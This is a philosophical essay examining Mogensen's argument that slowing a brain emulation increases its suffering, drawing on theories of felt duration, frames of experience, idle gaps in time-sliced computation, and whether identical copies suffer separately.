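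The view also makes rescuing a slowed emulation no less urgent than rescuing a human, because both suffer for a full minute during a minute's delay. Mogensen's forum post draws a similar conclusion about animals. The pied flycatcher, a small songbird, can see a light flicker at up to 146 flashes a second, while the leatherback turtle manages about 15. People who care about subjective time tend to give the bird extra weight because its experience runs faster. Mogensen would reduce that extra weight and give large, slow animals like the turtle more weight than these people do.

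He also expects slowing to affect pleasure the same way it affects pain. Slowing would then prolong the good parts of an emulation's life as much as the bad parts, and an emulation whose life was pleasant on balance would benefit.

The tenfold figure depends not only on an assumption about time but also on each second of the slowed run hurting as much as a second at full speed. Stafforini's idea that slowing reduces the "density of experience" contradicts this. So does the suggestion that an emulation feels nothing while its processor sits idle between updates. If so, slowing a run by adding idle time would add hardly any pain.

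### Judged duration and felt duration

Mogensen asks what subjective duration is before asking whether it matters. He sets aside *judged duration*, how much time a person believes has passed, because such beliefs don't make a pain better or worse. The subjective-time view depends instead on *felt duration*, the conscious experience of time as passing at a certain rate.

Psychologists have mostly studied judged duration, but some evidence suggests that it can vary independently of how fast time seems to pass. Mogensen cites experiments by Droit-Volet, Wearden and others in which people heard sounds lasting up to half a minute. Their reports of time passing slowly or quickly were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted, though a relation did appear for longer intervals. The working paper adds that people with depression feel time dragging, yet their estimates of duration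 don't differ significantly from other people's.

Felt duration is hard to define, however. Wearden and colleagues suspect that many reports of time flying are inferences. A person looks at a clock after a party, sees that it is later than she thought, and concludes that time went quickly, though she did not feel it passing quickly during the party. Mogensen infers that we poorly understand what felt duration is, and that our intuitions about its importance deserve little trust until we have a theory of what it consists in.

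Whether felt duration or clock time determines the amount of suffering matters even for ordinary humans, because time seems to pass more slowly when we are in pain and faster when we are enjoying ourselves. If felt duration is the right measure, an hour of misery contains more suffering than it would if we measured by the clock, and an hour of delight contains less happiness. This would explain a claim that some philosophers make and others find mysterious, that an hour of intense happiness can't make up for an hour of equally intense suffering. Mogensen presents this as a reason to settle the question, but it also modestly supports the subjective-time view, which explains the asymmetry by a difference in felt duration rather than treating it as a basic fact.

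He examines two theories of felt duration and finds both attractive as accounts of the feeling. They could both be right, since time might feel slow to a person in a car crash for one reason and to a hummingbird for another.

### Felt duration as the speed of thought

People in mortal danger often report that time slowed down. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such reports by the speed of thought, an explanation Mogensen calls the cognitivist theory. On this view, we are aware of outside events, of our own thinking, and of how the two relate in time. In an emergency, thinking speeds up, so more of it fits between the start of a skid and the moment the car stops, and the skid seems long. Phillips holds that we notice the extra thoughts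 directly, while Arstila holds that we notice them through their effects, for instance by finding that we can shift our attention or start a new action unusually often.

Mogensen accepts that this may be a good explanation of the feeling. But suppose two people have equally intense pains for the same few seconds, and one of them thinks faster relative to what is going on around her. It is hard to see why that alone would make her pain worse. How quickly she remembers and imagines things while feeling a burning sensation seems to be a fact about her thoughts that has no bearing on how bad the burning is. If felt duration is just this relative pace of thought, he argues, it never mattered, and it seemed to matter only because we were vague about what it was.

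Faster thinking could still make pain worse indirectly, because dwelling on a pain or expecting it to grow can intensify it. But that is an effect of intensity, and the question is what duration contributes when intensity stays fixed. Mogensen adds in the working paper that nobody knows whether such effects would make pain more or less intense, because someone who can shift her attention more quickly might shift it away from the pain as easily as towards it.

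One objection to this style of argument is that a description of pain in terms of firing neurons also leaves us indifferent, yet few people conclude that pain doesn't matter. Our indifference to a theoretical description of felt duration may therefore be no reason to think felt duration doesn't matter. Mogensen answers that the cases differ. We know what pain is like well enough to keep our judgement of it when a neuroscientist describes it in unfamiliar terms, but we don't know felt duration that well. The cognitivist theory also describes felt duration in terms of conscious thoughts and perceptions, which we know from experience, so our indifference can't be blamed on a gap between scientific language and the language of experience. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but it won't persuade someone who is more confident that felt duration matters than that the cognitivist theory is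 true.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies to the 2023 preprint of Mogensen's paper. The thesis prefers the cognitive account to the rival based on frames, but rejects the claim that the speed of cognition is a poor basis for measuring wellbeing. It contrasts a "container view", which treats wellbeing as an amount of value located somewhere in the universe, with a "subject view", on which wellbeing has value only because it is good or bad for someone. If the subject view is right, we should ask how much happens to the subject, and less happens in an hour to a slowed mind than to a fast one. The thesis also discusses Mogensen's response that we are our feelings. On that view, there would be no subject apart from the pain, and so nothing further whose quantity could vary with the speed of thought.

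On the cognitivist theory, how long an experience feels to a slowed emulation depends on the emulation's surroundings. If its virtual world slows down with it, its thoughts keep the same pace relative to the events it perceives, and a virtual car crash feels as long as before. If it watches our world through a camera, its thoughts lag behind and everything outside seems to rush past. It would be strange if unplugging the camera changed how bad a headache was, and this supports Mogensen's view that the relation between thought and outside events has no importance in itself.

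The theory also works poorly for comparing very different minds, because nobody has found a natural unit for measuring an amount of thinking. Mogensen likens the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This problem doesn't arise for copies of one emulation running at different speeds, since they think the same thoughts.

### Felt duration as a number of frames

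In 1864 the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested that conscious experience is a succession of separate moments, like the frames of a film, and that we measure time by how quickly they follow one another. He imagined that a person with a different frame rate could watch a shotgun shell fly through the air, or see mountains form. Carla Merino-Rajme has developed this idea into what she calls the quantum theory of felt duration. Each frame, or quantum, presents a brief stretch of the world and feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer the more frames it takes up.

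Merino-Rajme thinks that we form a rough impression of the number of frames, as one can estimate the size of a crowd at a glance. Mogensen doubts that most of us are aware of frames, and prefers to leave this claim out. He suggests that a frame can be the unit of felt time whether or not anyone counts frames, just as the standard metre bar was once the unit of length.

Mogensen rejects measuring suffering by counting painful frames of experience. Some experiments on vision suggest that experience comes in frames, though their interpretation is disputed. If it does, and each painful frame is one unit of suffering, a slowed emulation would be no worse off, because it goes through the same frames at any speed. But nothing about consciousness seems to require frames, so a mind whose experience flows continuously is at least possible. One could say that a minute of pain in such a mind contains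 no definite number of units, that it contains infinitely many, or that an unbroken stretch of experience counts as one. None of these answers gives sensible comparisons. If an unbroken stretch counts as one, for example, eight hours of continuous pain are no worse for such a mind than one second, provided that it is unconscious before and after.

So a defender of frames has to explain why dividing a pain into more frames would make it worse. Mogensen can think of two explanations.

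One explanation is that a mind with more frames per second perceives finer changes, and so might feel peaks of pain that a coarser mind blurs into an average. Some philosophers hold that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, so that a peak adds more badness than an equal trough removes. If badness is the square of intensity, for example, a moment of pain at intensity 8 followed by one at intensity 2 has a badness of 64 + 4 = 68, while two moments at the average of 5 have a badness of 25 + 25 = 50, so the finer mind would suffer more. But this explanation assumes that coarse minds feel the average, which is a guess, and it doesn't apply to steady pain, which has no peaks to blur. It also implies no difference between a slowed emulation and a fast one, because both have the same frames with the same peaks.

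### Gaps in experience and the limit 1 + *y*/*x*

The remaining explanation supposes that consciousness is intermittent. Each painful percept lasts a short time *x*, followed by an unconscious gap of length *y*. We don't notice the gaps because each percept represents the body as having hurt continuously over the moment just past. When time feels slow, percepts come more often with shorter gaps between them, so pain takes up a larger share of clock time.

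Mogensen shows that this can make a pain only so much worse. In a clock interval of length *T* there are *T*/(*x* + *y*) percepts, each lasting *x*, so

time filled with pain = *T* × *x* / (*x* + *y*)

Extra percepts can use up the gaps, but once the gaps have gone, pain fills the whole of *T* and there is no room for more. The largest possible increase is therefore

*T* ÷ [*T* × *x* / (*x* + *y*)] = (*x* + *y*) / *x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

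If percepts last 100 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 300, pain ordinarily fills a quarter of the time, so shortening the gaps can make it at most four times worse. Once the gaps are gone, a mind could fit in more percepts only by shortening each one, which would not increase the total time in pain. Nobody knows how long percepts and gaps really last. But on this account, an emulation running a million times faster than a brain could suffer a million times more per second only if conscious percepts occupied about a millionth of our waking lives.

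Mogensen has two further reservations. First, there is no evidence that percepts stay the same length when they become more frequent. They might shorten in proportion, in which case pain would not fill any more clock time. Second, even if the account is true, it does not show that felt duration matters in itself. On this account, more percepts are worse because pain fills more clock time, and felt duration would only be evidence of how much.

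Slowing an emulation keeps the number of percepts, *n*, the same and spreads them over a longer interval. If a tenfold slowdown stretches the percepts and the gaps between them evenly, each percept lasts 10*x* instead of *x*, and the time in pain rises from *nx* to 10*nx*. The pain is then ten times worse, however long the gaps are. The limit of 1 + *y*/*x* does not cap this increase, because it applies to packing more percepts into a fixed interval. If the slowdown lengthens only the gaps, the time in pain stays at *nx* and the pain is no worse.

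A reader of Mogensen's forum post asked what would happen if percepts had no length at all. Isolated instants of pain would add up to zero clock time, however many there were, so clock time can't be the right measure of suffering if each instant hurts. Counting the instants seems better, and slowing an emulation doesn't change the count. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would have to think about, and first compared it to a puzzle about probability, where an event can have a probability of zero and still be possible. The clock-time view is therefore easier to defend if percepts have some duration.

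### One second of pain and two

Most people who hold the subjective-time view do so because they find it obvious that Simone's simulated lives, which contain the same experiences at different speeds, are equally good or bad, not because of a theory of felt duration. Mogensen considers two arguments that these lives are equally good or bad.

One argument is that the copies could not tell their lives apart, and that experiences nobody could tell apart have the same value. But a minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes is indistinguishable from the last minute of a real six-minute pain, and it is clearly less bad than the whole six minutes. For the argument to work, the copies' experiences must match throughout, so we must say which moment of one life to compare with which moment of another.

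If we pair moments by clock time, then half an hour after both runs begin, a fast copy may be in middle age while a slow one is still a newborn, and it would be easy to tell them apart. Pairing moments by simulated time makes them match perfectly, but it assumes that simulated time is the right way to line them up, which is close to what the argument was meant to prove. Mogensen accepts that pairing by clock time begs the question in favor of the opposite conclusion.

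A neutral rule would be that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way of pairing their moments so that no pair differs to the subject. Mogensen shows that this rule is too generous. Imagine a mind that comes into existence, feels a perfectly constant pain for one second, and vanishes. It remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. Now imagine that the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. Pair each moment *t* of the first pain with the moment 2*t* of the second:

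*f*(*t*) = 2*t*, so that 0 ↦ 0, 0.5 ↦ 1, and 1 ↦ 2

The rule pairs every moment of each pain with a moment of the other that feels the same, which makes the two pains indistinguishable. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse. Experiences can therefore match moment by moment without being equally bad, so the match between Simone's copies doesn't prove that their lives are equally bad.

One commenter on the forum post suspected a mathematical trick, since one can also pair every number between 0 and 1 with a number between 0 and 2, and this doesn't make the two ranges the same. Mogensen replied that his rule also requires the paired moments to feel the same to the subject, as they do in his example.

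An earlier version of the example appears in *Subjective Duration* (Lee 2013), an unpublished draft that Mogensen cites. Lee matches five minutes of constant pain with fifteen by pairing each moment *t* with 3*t*. He thinks that experience over time is nothing more than the series of its momentary states, and concludes that the two pains don't differ intrinsically in how they feel. The common-sense view is that fifteen minutes of pain are more pain than five, but on Lee's view this may be a theoretical assumption that introspection doesn't support. Mogensen instead trusts the judgement that the longer pain is worse, and gives up the principle that matching experiences have equal value.

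Vacchablogga's objection that more pain is worse only when all else is equal, written three years before Mogensen's working paper, has some force against applying this argument to a slowed emulation. Mogensen says that the two-second pain is like the one-second pain at every point, only twice as long. But the rate at which a mind runs may not be visible at any single point. If the mind runs at its usual speed in both cases, it does twice as much processing in two seconds, and defenders of the subjective-time view can agree that the longer pain is worse. If the two-second pain is the one-second pain run at half speed, the two sides disagree about whether it is worse. Vacchablogga admits to a lingering feeling that the longer pain is worse even then, but attributes the feeling to a bad argument.

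The example therefore refutes the argument based on what the copies can tell, without showing that slowing adds suffering. Anyone who holds that the copies' lives are equal now needs a further argument. Simone's copies match in every processing step as well as every moment of experience, unlike a one-second and a two-second pain in a mind that runs at constant speed. The example doesn't refute a principle that requires both kinds of match, but that principle rests on facts about computation and no longer on what it is like to be the copy.

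### What a model of computation leaves out

The other argument for equal lives starts from the facts that the copies' computers perform the same computation and that the Turing-machine model doesn't include durations. Mogensen objects that this gives undue weight to a familiar defect in the model. Critics of computational theories of mind have long complained that Turing machines leave out time. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port wrote in 1995 that a full account of cognition must describe "not merely what processes occur but how those processes unfold in time". Defenders of those theories mostly accepted the point and answered that one can add timing to the model, for example by stating how long the brain takes to perform each operation. But if both sides agree that the bare model is incomplete, the fact that it leaves out time can't show that time is unimportant.

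In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap without discussing Mogensen. They survey fourteen challenges to the idea that computers could be conscious or that computational organisation settles what is conscious, including "physical time matters". They note that a computational account has no ready answer to what a mind would feel if its computer sat motionless for centuries between steps. They also draw on work on real-time computing, where correct timing is part of the task. (A controller that correctly calculates when to fire a car's airbag, but finishes a second late, has failed.) They classify this challenge as one that calls for a richer notion of computation but leaves conscious computers possible.

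However, a richer notion that includes timing doesn't necessarily favour the clock-time view. The airbag controller has to keep pace with a crash, but an emulation whose virtual world slows down with it misses no deadlines. The timing relations inside its brain, such as a spike's delay relative to how fast a voltage leaks away, are also the same at every speed. Even with all of this timing added to the model, the slow run would differ from the fast one only in how long it takes on the clock. Mogensen is right that the bare model doesn't prove this difference irrelevant, but whether anything shows that it matters is a separate question.

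One can also argue for equality without mentioning computation. If two identical living brains went through the same physical events, but signals in one travelled twice as fast and the intervals between firings were half as long, many people would say that any believable theory of consciousness must give the two experiences the same value. Mogensen replies that his objection applies to any model, computational or not, that lists mental states in order without specifying how long they last. Experience takes time, he argues, so such a list is incomplete, and we shouldn't draw conclusions about value from what it omits. He can point to only one thing that such a model fails to explain, which is that experience unfolds in time, and he grants that one may still doubt whether this matters ethically. He claims that people who think the two experiences are equal in value need a better reason than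 the model's omission of duration, but he doesn't claim that the values differ. People who find the equality obvious will probably feel that they don't need a reason.

### Pruss's slowed pleasures

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2016) found in *Pleasure and pain are discrete* that ordinary beliefs about duration contradict one another. In his example, Alice lives for an hour in unchanging pleasure. Bob lives for two hours, each with the same experiences as Alice's hour. Chuck has Bob's whole stream of experience at double speed, so he lives for one hour.

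Chuck and Bob have the same experiences, so their lives seem equally pleasant. But Chuck and Alice feel the same pleasure at every moment of the same hour, so their lives seem equally pleasant too. Then Alice's life is as pleasant as Bob's, even though Bob has twice as much pleasure. Supporters of the clock-time view deny that Chuck does as well as Bob, while supporters of the subjective-time view deny that Chuck does only as well as Alice. Pruss wanted to keep both beliefs, so he rejected the assumption that pleasure can be continuous. If pleasure comes in separate pieces, Chuck has as many pieces as Bob and twice as many as Alice.

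*Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again* (Pruss, 2020) returns to the puzzle with a case close to a slowed emulation. Pruss imagines enjoying the arcade game Asteroids while the game and his brain slow down together. He would notice nothing, and it seems he would get the same total pleasure over a longer time. Yet ten minutes of a constant pleasure are worth about twice as much as five, and slowing someone's life by half is one way to give him ten minutes instead of five.

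Even if time comes in tiny indivisible steps, a pleasure run at half speed occupies twice as many of them, so if each step counts, it is worth twice as much. Vasco, a reader who questioned Mogensen on the forum, gave a simple example in which a mind has only two states, 0 for unconscious and 1 for conscious, and each moment in state 1 is worth one unit of welfare. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 is worth two units. At half speed it becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which is worth four. Mogensen replied that a frame of experience might span any number of these steps, in which case there is no need to count each one separately.

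Pruss looked for such a larger unit in the brain. Suppose that the brain contains a clock and that only its ticks are pleasant. A slowed brain has as many ticks as a fast one, but each tick takes twice as long, so the same puzzle arises about each tick. Pruss responds by denying that there is any pleasure or pain at an instant. He compares the brain's clock to those processor chips that mark time by the fall of a voltage from high to low, which takes a little while and so can't happen at a single instant. On his proposal, a pleasure consists of one whole transition of this kind together with some further state of the brain that isn't pleasant in itself. A slower transition is still one transition, so the slowed game contains the same number of pleasures, and the same would go for pains.

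The proposal predates Mogensen's paper, but it bears on the one-second and two-second pains. If nothing hurts at an instant, one cannot pair the pains instant by instant. When the mind runs at constant speed, the two-second pain is worse because it contains twice as many painful transitions. It is no worse when it is a slowed version of the one-second pain. Unlike either of the simple views, the proposal is consistent with both intuitions.

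Pruss calls his brain clock a toy model, and nobody has identified transitions in the brain that could play this role. Mogensen's objection to counting frames also applies, because a mind without transitions would have no pains to count, however much it seemed to hurt. Pruss would have to say that such a mind is impossible. For an emulation, we would also have to decide which transitions to count. A chip's clock keeps ticking while the program waits between updates, so if those ticks counted, a slower run would contain more of them. On Pruss's proposal, slowing leaves suffering unchanged only if the relevant transitions belong to the emulated brain.

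### If neither kind of time matters

Even if felt duration doesn't matter in itself, slowing might not make suffering worse, because clock time might not matter in itself either. In the working paper, Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration has any basic importance. On this view, longer pains are worse because of some deeper property of the experience that usually accompanies length, much as taller people tend to weigh more although height itself has no weight. He doesn't say what the property is, but he allows that experiences involving the same computation might share it, and a slowed emulation carries out the same computation as a fast one.

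In that case, Mogensen could be right about everything in his paper and slowing would still leave suffering unchanged. His arguments would have removed one reason for thinking so, but there could be another. The conclusion that a run at *s* = 0.1 is ten times worse also requires the premise that clock time measures what is bad about a lasting pain, and his only argument for that premise is the failure of its best-known rival.

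Lee's view is harder for an operator to act on. He used to think we could not accept that there is no intrinsic measure of how long a pain feels, but now thinks we should. If there is no straightforward way to add up pain over time, there is no settled answer to whether the slow run contains more suffering than the fast one or the same amount. Lee recognises that this would also trouble non-hedonists, since almost every theory of what matters gives some weight to quantities of pleasure and pain.

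## What happens between the steps of a time-sliced run

On the clock-time view, slowing an emulation tenfold makes its pain ten times worse only if the pain lasts for the whole longer run. But a computer that slows an emulation by adding idle waits does nothing for most of that time. An emulation that takes turns with others has longer gaps, during which its state stays in memory while the processor runs the others. So on this view, whether slowing adds to suffering depends on whether an emulation in pain is still in pain during the gaps.

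### Signals that wait for the next tick

Lowering the processor's clock rate also leaves gaps, because a processor works in very short bursts and a lower rate lengthens the idle time between them. At each tick of a chip's clock, electrical signals pass through the logic gates, settle at their new values, and stay there until the next tick, when the chip records the result. At 1.85 gigahertz, the ticks are 0.54 nanoseconds apart. If engineers halve the clock rate and change nothing else, the signals settle just as quickly, so the extra 0.54 nanoseconds between ticks is all idle time.

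Engineers often lower a chip's voltage along with its clock rate. The transistors then take longer to switch, so some of the extra time is spent switching rather than waiting. Analog hardware such as the BrainScaleS-2 chip is a clearer exception, because slowing it stretches the process itself and adds no waits.

The difference matters because an emulation may be no worse off if its processor spends longer waiting between steps. Similarly, a patient under a general anaesthetic is no worse off, other things being equal, if her operation takes four hours instead of two.

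### Whether pain lasts through a gap

An emulation's pain might last from one update to the next, as a photograph stays on a screen until another picture replaces it, even if the computer is doing nothing. Or the pain might stop between updates and resume where it left off, like recorded music that is paused and restarted.

On the clock-time view, the total amount of pain depends greatly on which of these is right. Suppose the ten-minute pain from before, at five units a minute, is slowed to *s* = 0.01 with idle waits. The run takes 1,000 minutes, but its six million updates would take 4.4 microseconds each on Schöfmann and colleagues' chips, or about 26 seconds of computing in all. If the pain lasts through the waits, the total is 5,000 units. If it stops during them, the total is 2.2 units, however long the operator makes the waits. Someone who holds the clock-time view and thinks that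 pain stops during the waits therefore has no objection to slowing a run this way, though they would still prefer faster chips, which shorten the computing time. On the subjective-time view, the total is 50 units in every case.

The argument that pain lasts between steps implies, implausibly, that stored backups suffer too. It starts from Mogensen's remark that a discrete state can occupy more or less time. If being in pain consists in being in a certain state, and the computer stays in that state until the next update, then the pain should last until then too. But a backup on a disk records the same state as the computer's working memory. If an operator saved a suffering emulation once an hour, then by this argument each file would be in pain until the operator deleted it.

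While the machine is computing an update, some neurons have their new voltages and others still have the old ones, so the contents of memory don't match the state of a brain at any one moment. They match only when the update is complete and the machine is idle. If suffering consisted in the stored state, the emulation would suffer during the idle periods and perhaps not while it was running.

Pain in people depends on activity, and an emulation's activity stops in a gap, which makes it more likely that the pain stops too. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, describes chatbots built on language models in a similar way. A computer can suspend such a program between word-fragments, or even while computing one, without changing its final output. He suggests that if the program had a self at all, that self would come into being briefly with each exchange and lie dormant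 in between. He offers this as a fitting way to talk, and doubts that there is a hidden fact for it to describe. He also contrasts these programs with brains, which nobody can halt in mid-action and which stay electrically active even in sleep. So no human has ever experienced the kind of gap an emulation would have.

### Evidence that experience comes in windows

Human experience might still come in separate moments. Many experiments show that what people consciously see at one instant depends on what appears a little later, usually within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020), in *All in Good Time*, reviewed effects that last much longer. They concluded that the brain processes visual input continuously and unconsciously for a substantial period, then produces a conscious percept at a discrete moment.

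Their own laboratory had reported an example the year before. Observers saw a vertical line at the centre of a screen, followed by further lines on either side, which looked like two streams moving outwards. They attended to one stream. In some lines, the lower half was offset slightly to the left or right of the upper half. When only the first line was offset, observers saw the whole stream as offset, although the later lines were straight. When a later line was offset in the opposite direction, the two offsets cancelled, and observers could not report them separately. This happened across intervals of up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the observer. Offsets that were close together in time did not combine if they fell into different windows, which is hard to explain if the brain simply averages over the recent past.

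Critics find the evidence for discrete experience weak. In a 2018 reply to *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016), Tomer Fekete and colleagues argued that the data were equally compatible with continuous perception, and that networks of neurons cannot replace their contents as abruptly as the proposal requires. The psychologist Peter White reviewed several such proposals the same year. He thought nobody had refuted the idea, but the evidence didn't consistently support any particular length for the supposed frames. Their length may not be fixed. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* describes a model in which a frame stretches to fit an unbroken run of important stimuli.

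Even if Herzog's group is right, it doesn't follow that consciousness has gaps. The experiments concern how the brain updates what a person sees. A percept could remain until the next one replaces it, like the photograph on the screen, while the brain unconsciously prepares the next one. Reports that observers give after a stream of lines has ended can't settle whether they were conscious throughout it. Pain may also work differently from vision. The experiments therefore provide neither a value for the gap *y* in Mogensen's limit of 1 + *y*/*x* nor evidence about what an emulation would feel while its processor was idle.

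### Slices shorter than a pain

The long windows do suggest that experience takes time to produce. If a conscious percept needs 450 milliseconds of brain activity, an emulation that advances by 0.1 milliseconds per update needs 4,500 updates to produce one. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig use these effects to argue against theories on which adequate processing in the brain's sensory areas, given some background conditions, is enough to make a person conscious of a feature. If they are right, a few milliseconds of activity in the areas that register an injury would not by itself be a conscious pain.

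The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have proposed a model of consciousness with countable steps. In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), the model has a clock that ticks about ten times a second. Many unconscious processors submit pieces of information to a competition that lasts *h* ticks. One tick later, every processor receives the winning piece simultaneously, and *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) defines conscious attention as this reception. (A subjective feeling such as pain requires more than attention.) If *h* were 5, a computer running the model in three-tick slices would need two slices to produce one moment of attention, and the first slice would contain no conscious attention to that piece of information.

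But an operator can't prevent pain by cutting slices short, because the saved state contains the half-finished competition and the next slice completes it. Likewise, in an emulated brain, spikes travelling between neurons when the processor stops will arrive when it starts again. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James contrasted ordinary consciousness, which extends a little way into the past and future, with a glow-worm's spark that lights only the point it covers. Shanahan considers whether a program that works in separate steps would be limited to such sparks. He concludes that nothing in its structure requires this, since each step has the preceding text available and affects what comes next. An emulation's voltages and travelling spikes also carry its recent past into each slice.

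Very short slices make it harder to say that pain stops and resumes. With one-second bursts, one can say that the emulation hurts during the bursts and feels nothing between them. But with an idle wait after every update, each burst contains only 1/4,500 of a percept, which is too short to contain a pain, yet the run as a whole produces everything that a continuous run would. Someone who holds the clock-time view must then decide how long such a pain lasts. They could time it from its first update to its last, which includes the waits and means that slowing makes the pain worse, or they could add up only the computing time. The second method seems better when the gaps are long, just as we wouldn't say that an interval makes a symphony longer. It is less clear that one can add up computing time in stretches too short for anyone to feel anything.

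### What theories of consciousness imply for an interrupted run

Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who observes that in computation "only sequence matters", and the interval between two states could be "a microsecond or a million years". Time-slicing preserves the sequence and its causes, because the saved state determines what happens next, just as it would have without the interruption. So most functionalists should expect a sliced run to contain the same pains as an uninterrupted one. They don't have to say that anything hurts during the gaps, since nothing in the emulation is causing anything else then.

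Seth takes the contrast with biological time as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he discusses influences on living neurons that a computer model may leave out, including electromagnetic fields, metabolism and fine-grained timing. He also considers "mortal" computation, which cannot be separated from the particular hardware that performs it. If consciousness required this kind of computation, stopping the hardware would stop the mind, and an operator could not restore it from a saved file.

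Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how strongly a system's physical parts act on one another as a whole. As Campero and colleagues explain, an ordinary computer has a low Φ at every level of description, because whatever network it simulates works only through components such as a serial processor. Under the theory, an emulation on such a machine would not suffer as a brain does, whether it ran smoothly or in slices. A machine built from physically connected artificial neurons might have a high Φ. The theory also counts inactive parts, provided they could act. If an operator halted such a machine but left its neurons powered and able to respond, the theory seems to imply that some experience would continue. Moving the state to a disk would end that experience, because the file lacks the neurons' causal powers. The theory therefore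 gives a reason to distinguish a halted machine from a stored backup, which the comparison with a screen did not.

Other theories identify consciousness with a continuous physical field. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden proposes the brain's electromagnetic field, partly because a single field could explain why a person's sights, sounds and pains form one experience. He predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. Gómez-Emilsson (2022) agrees in *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem*, but makes an exception for computers that come to use physical fields with well-defined boundaries. In such a computer, each halt might destroy or freeze the field pattern, which might take time to form again. A slice could then be too short for any pain. This would depend on how long the slice lasted in clock time, because the emulation's speed factor wouldn't change how fast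 the field forms.

For an operator who is unsure which theory of consciousness is right, the case for slicing depends on the hardware. On most functionalist views, slicing leaves the emulation's pain unchanged. On rival theories, it might prevent experience in field-based hardware, but these theories mostly imply that an emulation on an ordinary digital computer feels no pain even without slicing.

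### Scattered neurons and scrambled moments

If a mind can survive one gap, how thoroughly could someone break up its activity before the mind disappeared? In Arnold Zuboff's short story "The Story of a Brain" (1981), scientists keep a brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give its owner pleasant experiences. When an accident divides it in two, they join the halves by wire and then by radio. Later they replace the connection with a device for each half that supplies the signals it would have received from the other. They keep dividing the brain until each neuron lies in a separate bath, with its own device to make it fire at the right times. One of the scientists eventually realizes that if an experience requires only the right firings, wherever and whenever they occur, then neurons in ordinary heads already supply them and the project was unnecessary.

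In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a digital copy of a man named Paul Durham counts to ten while a computer calculates his brain's states at longer and longer intervals, and then in scrambled order on machines around the world. He notices no difference. He concludes that a mind can assemble itself from events scattered through the universe like dust, without any computer to put them in order.

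The counting proves less than Durham thinks. He would report noticing nothing whether or not the scrambling had affected his experience, because that report comes from the same brain states as the rest of the count. For the same reason, no emulation's testimony could show whether it felt anything in the gaps.

A functionalist can avoid Durham's conclusion by requiring that earlier states cause later ones. In a time-sliced run, each state still produces the next, even if it is stored on a disk overnight in between. In Zuboff's baths, the neurons no longer affect one another, and each would fire on schedule even if all the others died. Scrambling usually breaks the causal chain too. A computer can't work out the 5,000th state of a brain like the fly model before the 4,999th, so it must first run the brain in the normal order, store the results, and then replay them in a different order. Campero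 and colleagues describe the philosopher Colin Klein's comparison with a videotape of his life, which could go through the same sequence of states without computing anything or having a mind. On this account, any pain occurs in the original run, and the replay adds none.

A causal requirement makes experience depend partly on what would have happened in other circumstances. Critics find this strange because whether something hurts now seems to depend only on what is happening now. But anyone who rejects causal requirements for that reason has to explain why the neurons of strangers, taken together, don't already contain every possible agony.

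### Ten emulations on one machine

Suppose ten emulations share a machine, each running at the speed of a biological brain for a tenth of the time. Each runs for six simulated minutes in an hour, so together they produce 60, as much as a single emulation at *s* = 1. The table shows the suffering in one wall-clock hour if every emulation is in steady pain at five units a minute. The figures exclude the tiny waits within an ordinary run.

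| Arrangement | Subjective-time view | Clock-time view, if pain stops in the gaps | Clock-time view, if pain lasts through the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation at *s* = 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| One emulation at an average *s* of 0.1, machine otherwise idle | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Ten emulations taking turns, each at an average *s* of 0.1 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |

If an operator fills the idle time with nine more suffering emulations, total suffering is the same as before time-slicing, or ten times as great if pain lasts through the gaps.

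The table assumes ten separate minds. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, the philosopher Derek Shiller (2025) questions this assumption for the clusters of graphics processors that run language models. These clusters often interleave the calculations for many conversations. He argues that if one such calculation would be conscious when run alone, an interleaved cluster might contain many minds or at most one, and he finds both positions coherent. If interleaved emulations formed at most one mind, a single subject might live through a second of one person's toothache and then a second of another's holiday. There might also be a confused blend of the two, or no coherent experience at all.

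Elsewhere Shiller introduces the term "enbrainment" for the degree to which an algorithm's main parts have their own hardware. Human minds have fairly high enbrainment because different circuits serve different functions. Emulations that take turns on a conventional processor have low enbrainment because the same transistors may compute one emulation's visual cortex and, a moment later, another's response to pain. Shiller thinks enbrainment may matter for personal identity and for which physical systems really carry out a computation.

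It seems more natural, however, to count minds by which states affect one another. Each of the ten emulations has its own saved state, and no update of one reads the state of another. If one emulation had a toothache, it would complain about it, but the next would not know that anyone was in pain. A single subject that had both experiences could never compare them, or remember or mention having had both. Such a subject could exist, but nothing in the machine's behaviour gives us a reason to believe that it does.

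### Whether identical copies suffer separately

The ten might also be exact copies of one another in identical virtual worlds, all going through the same pain. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and argues for Duplication.

His main argument is ethical. If someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain, Unification implies that the copy adds no pain, which removes the obvious objection to making it. The universe is also quite likely infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere by chance. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain, because every pain we might cause already exists. A related argument concerns evidence. In such a universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background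 radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a few get 3.1 by chance. We trust our reading because correct readings are far more common. If identical experiences counted only once, correct readings would not be more common, and we would learn nothing from the measurement.

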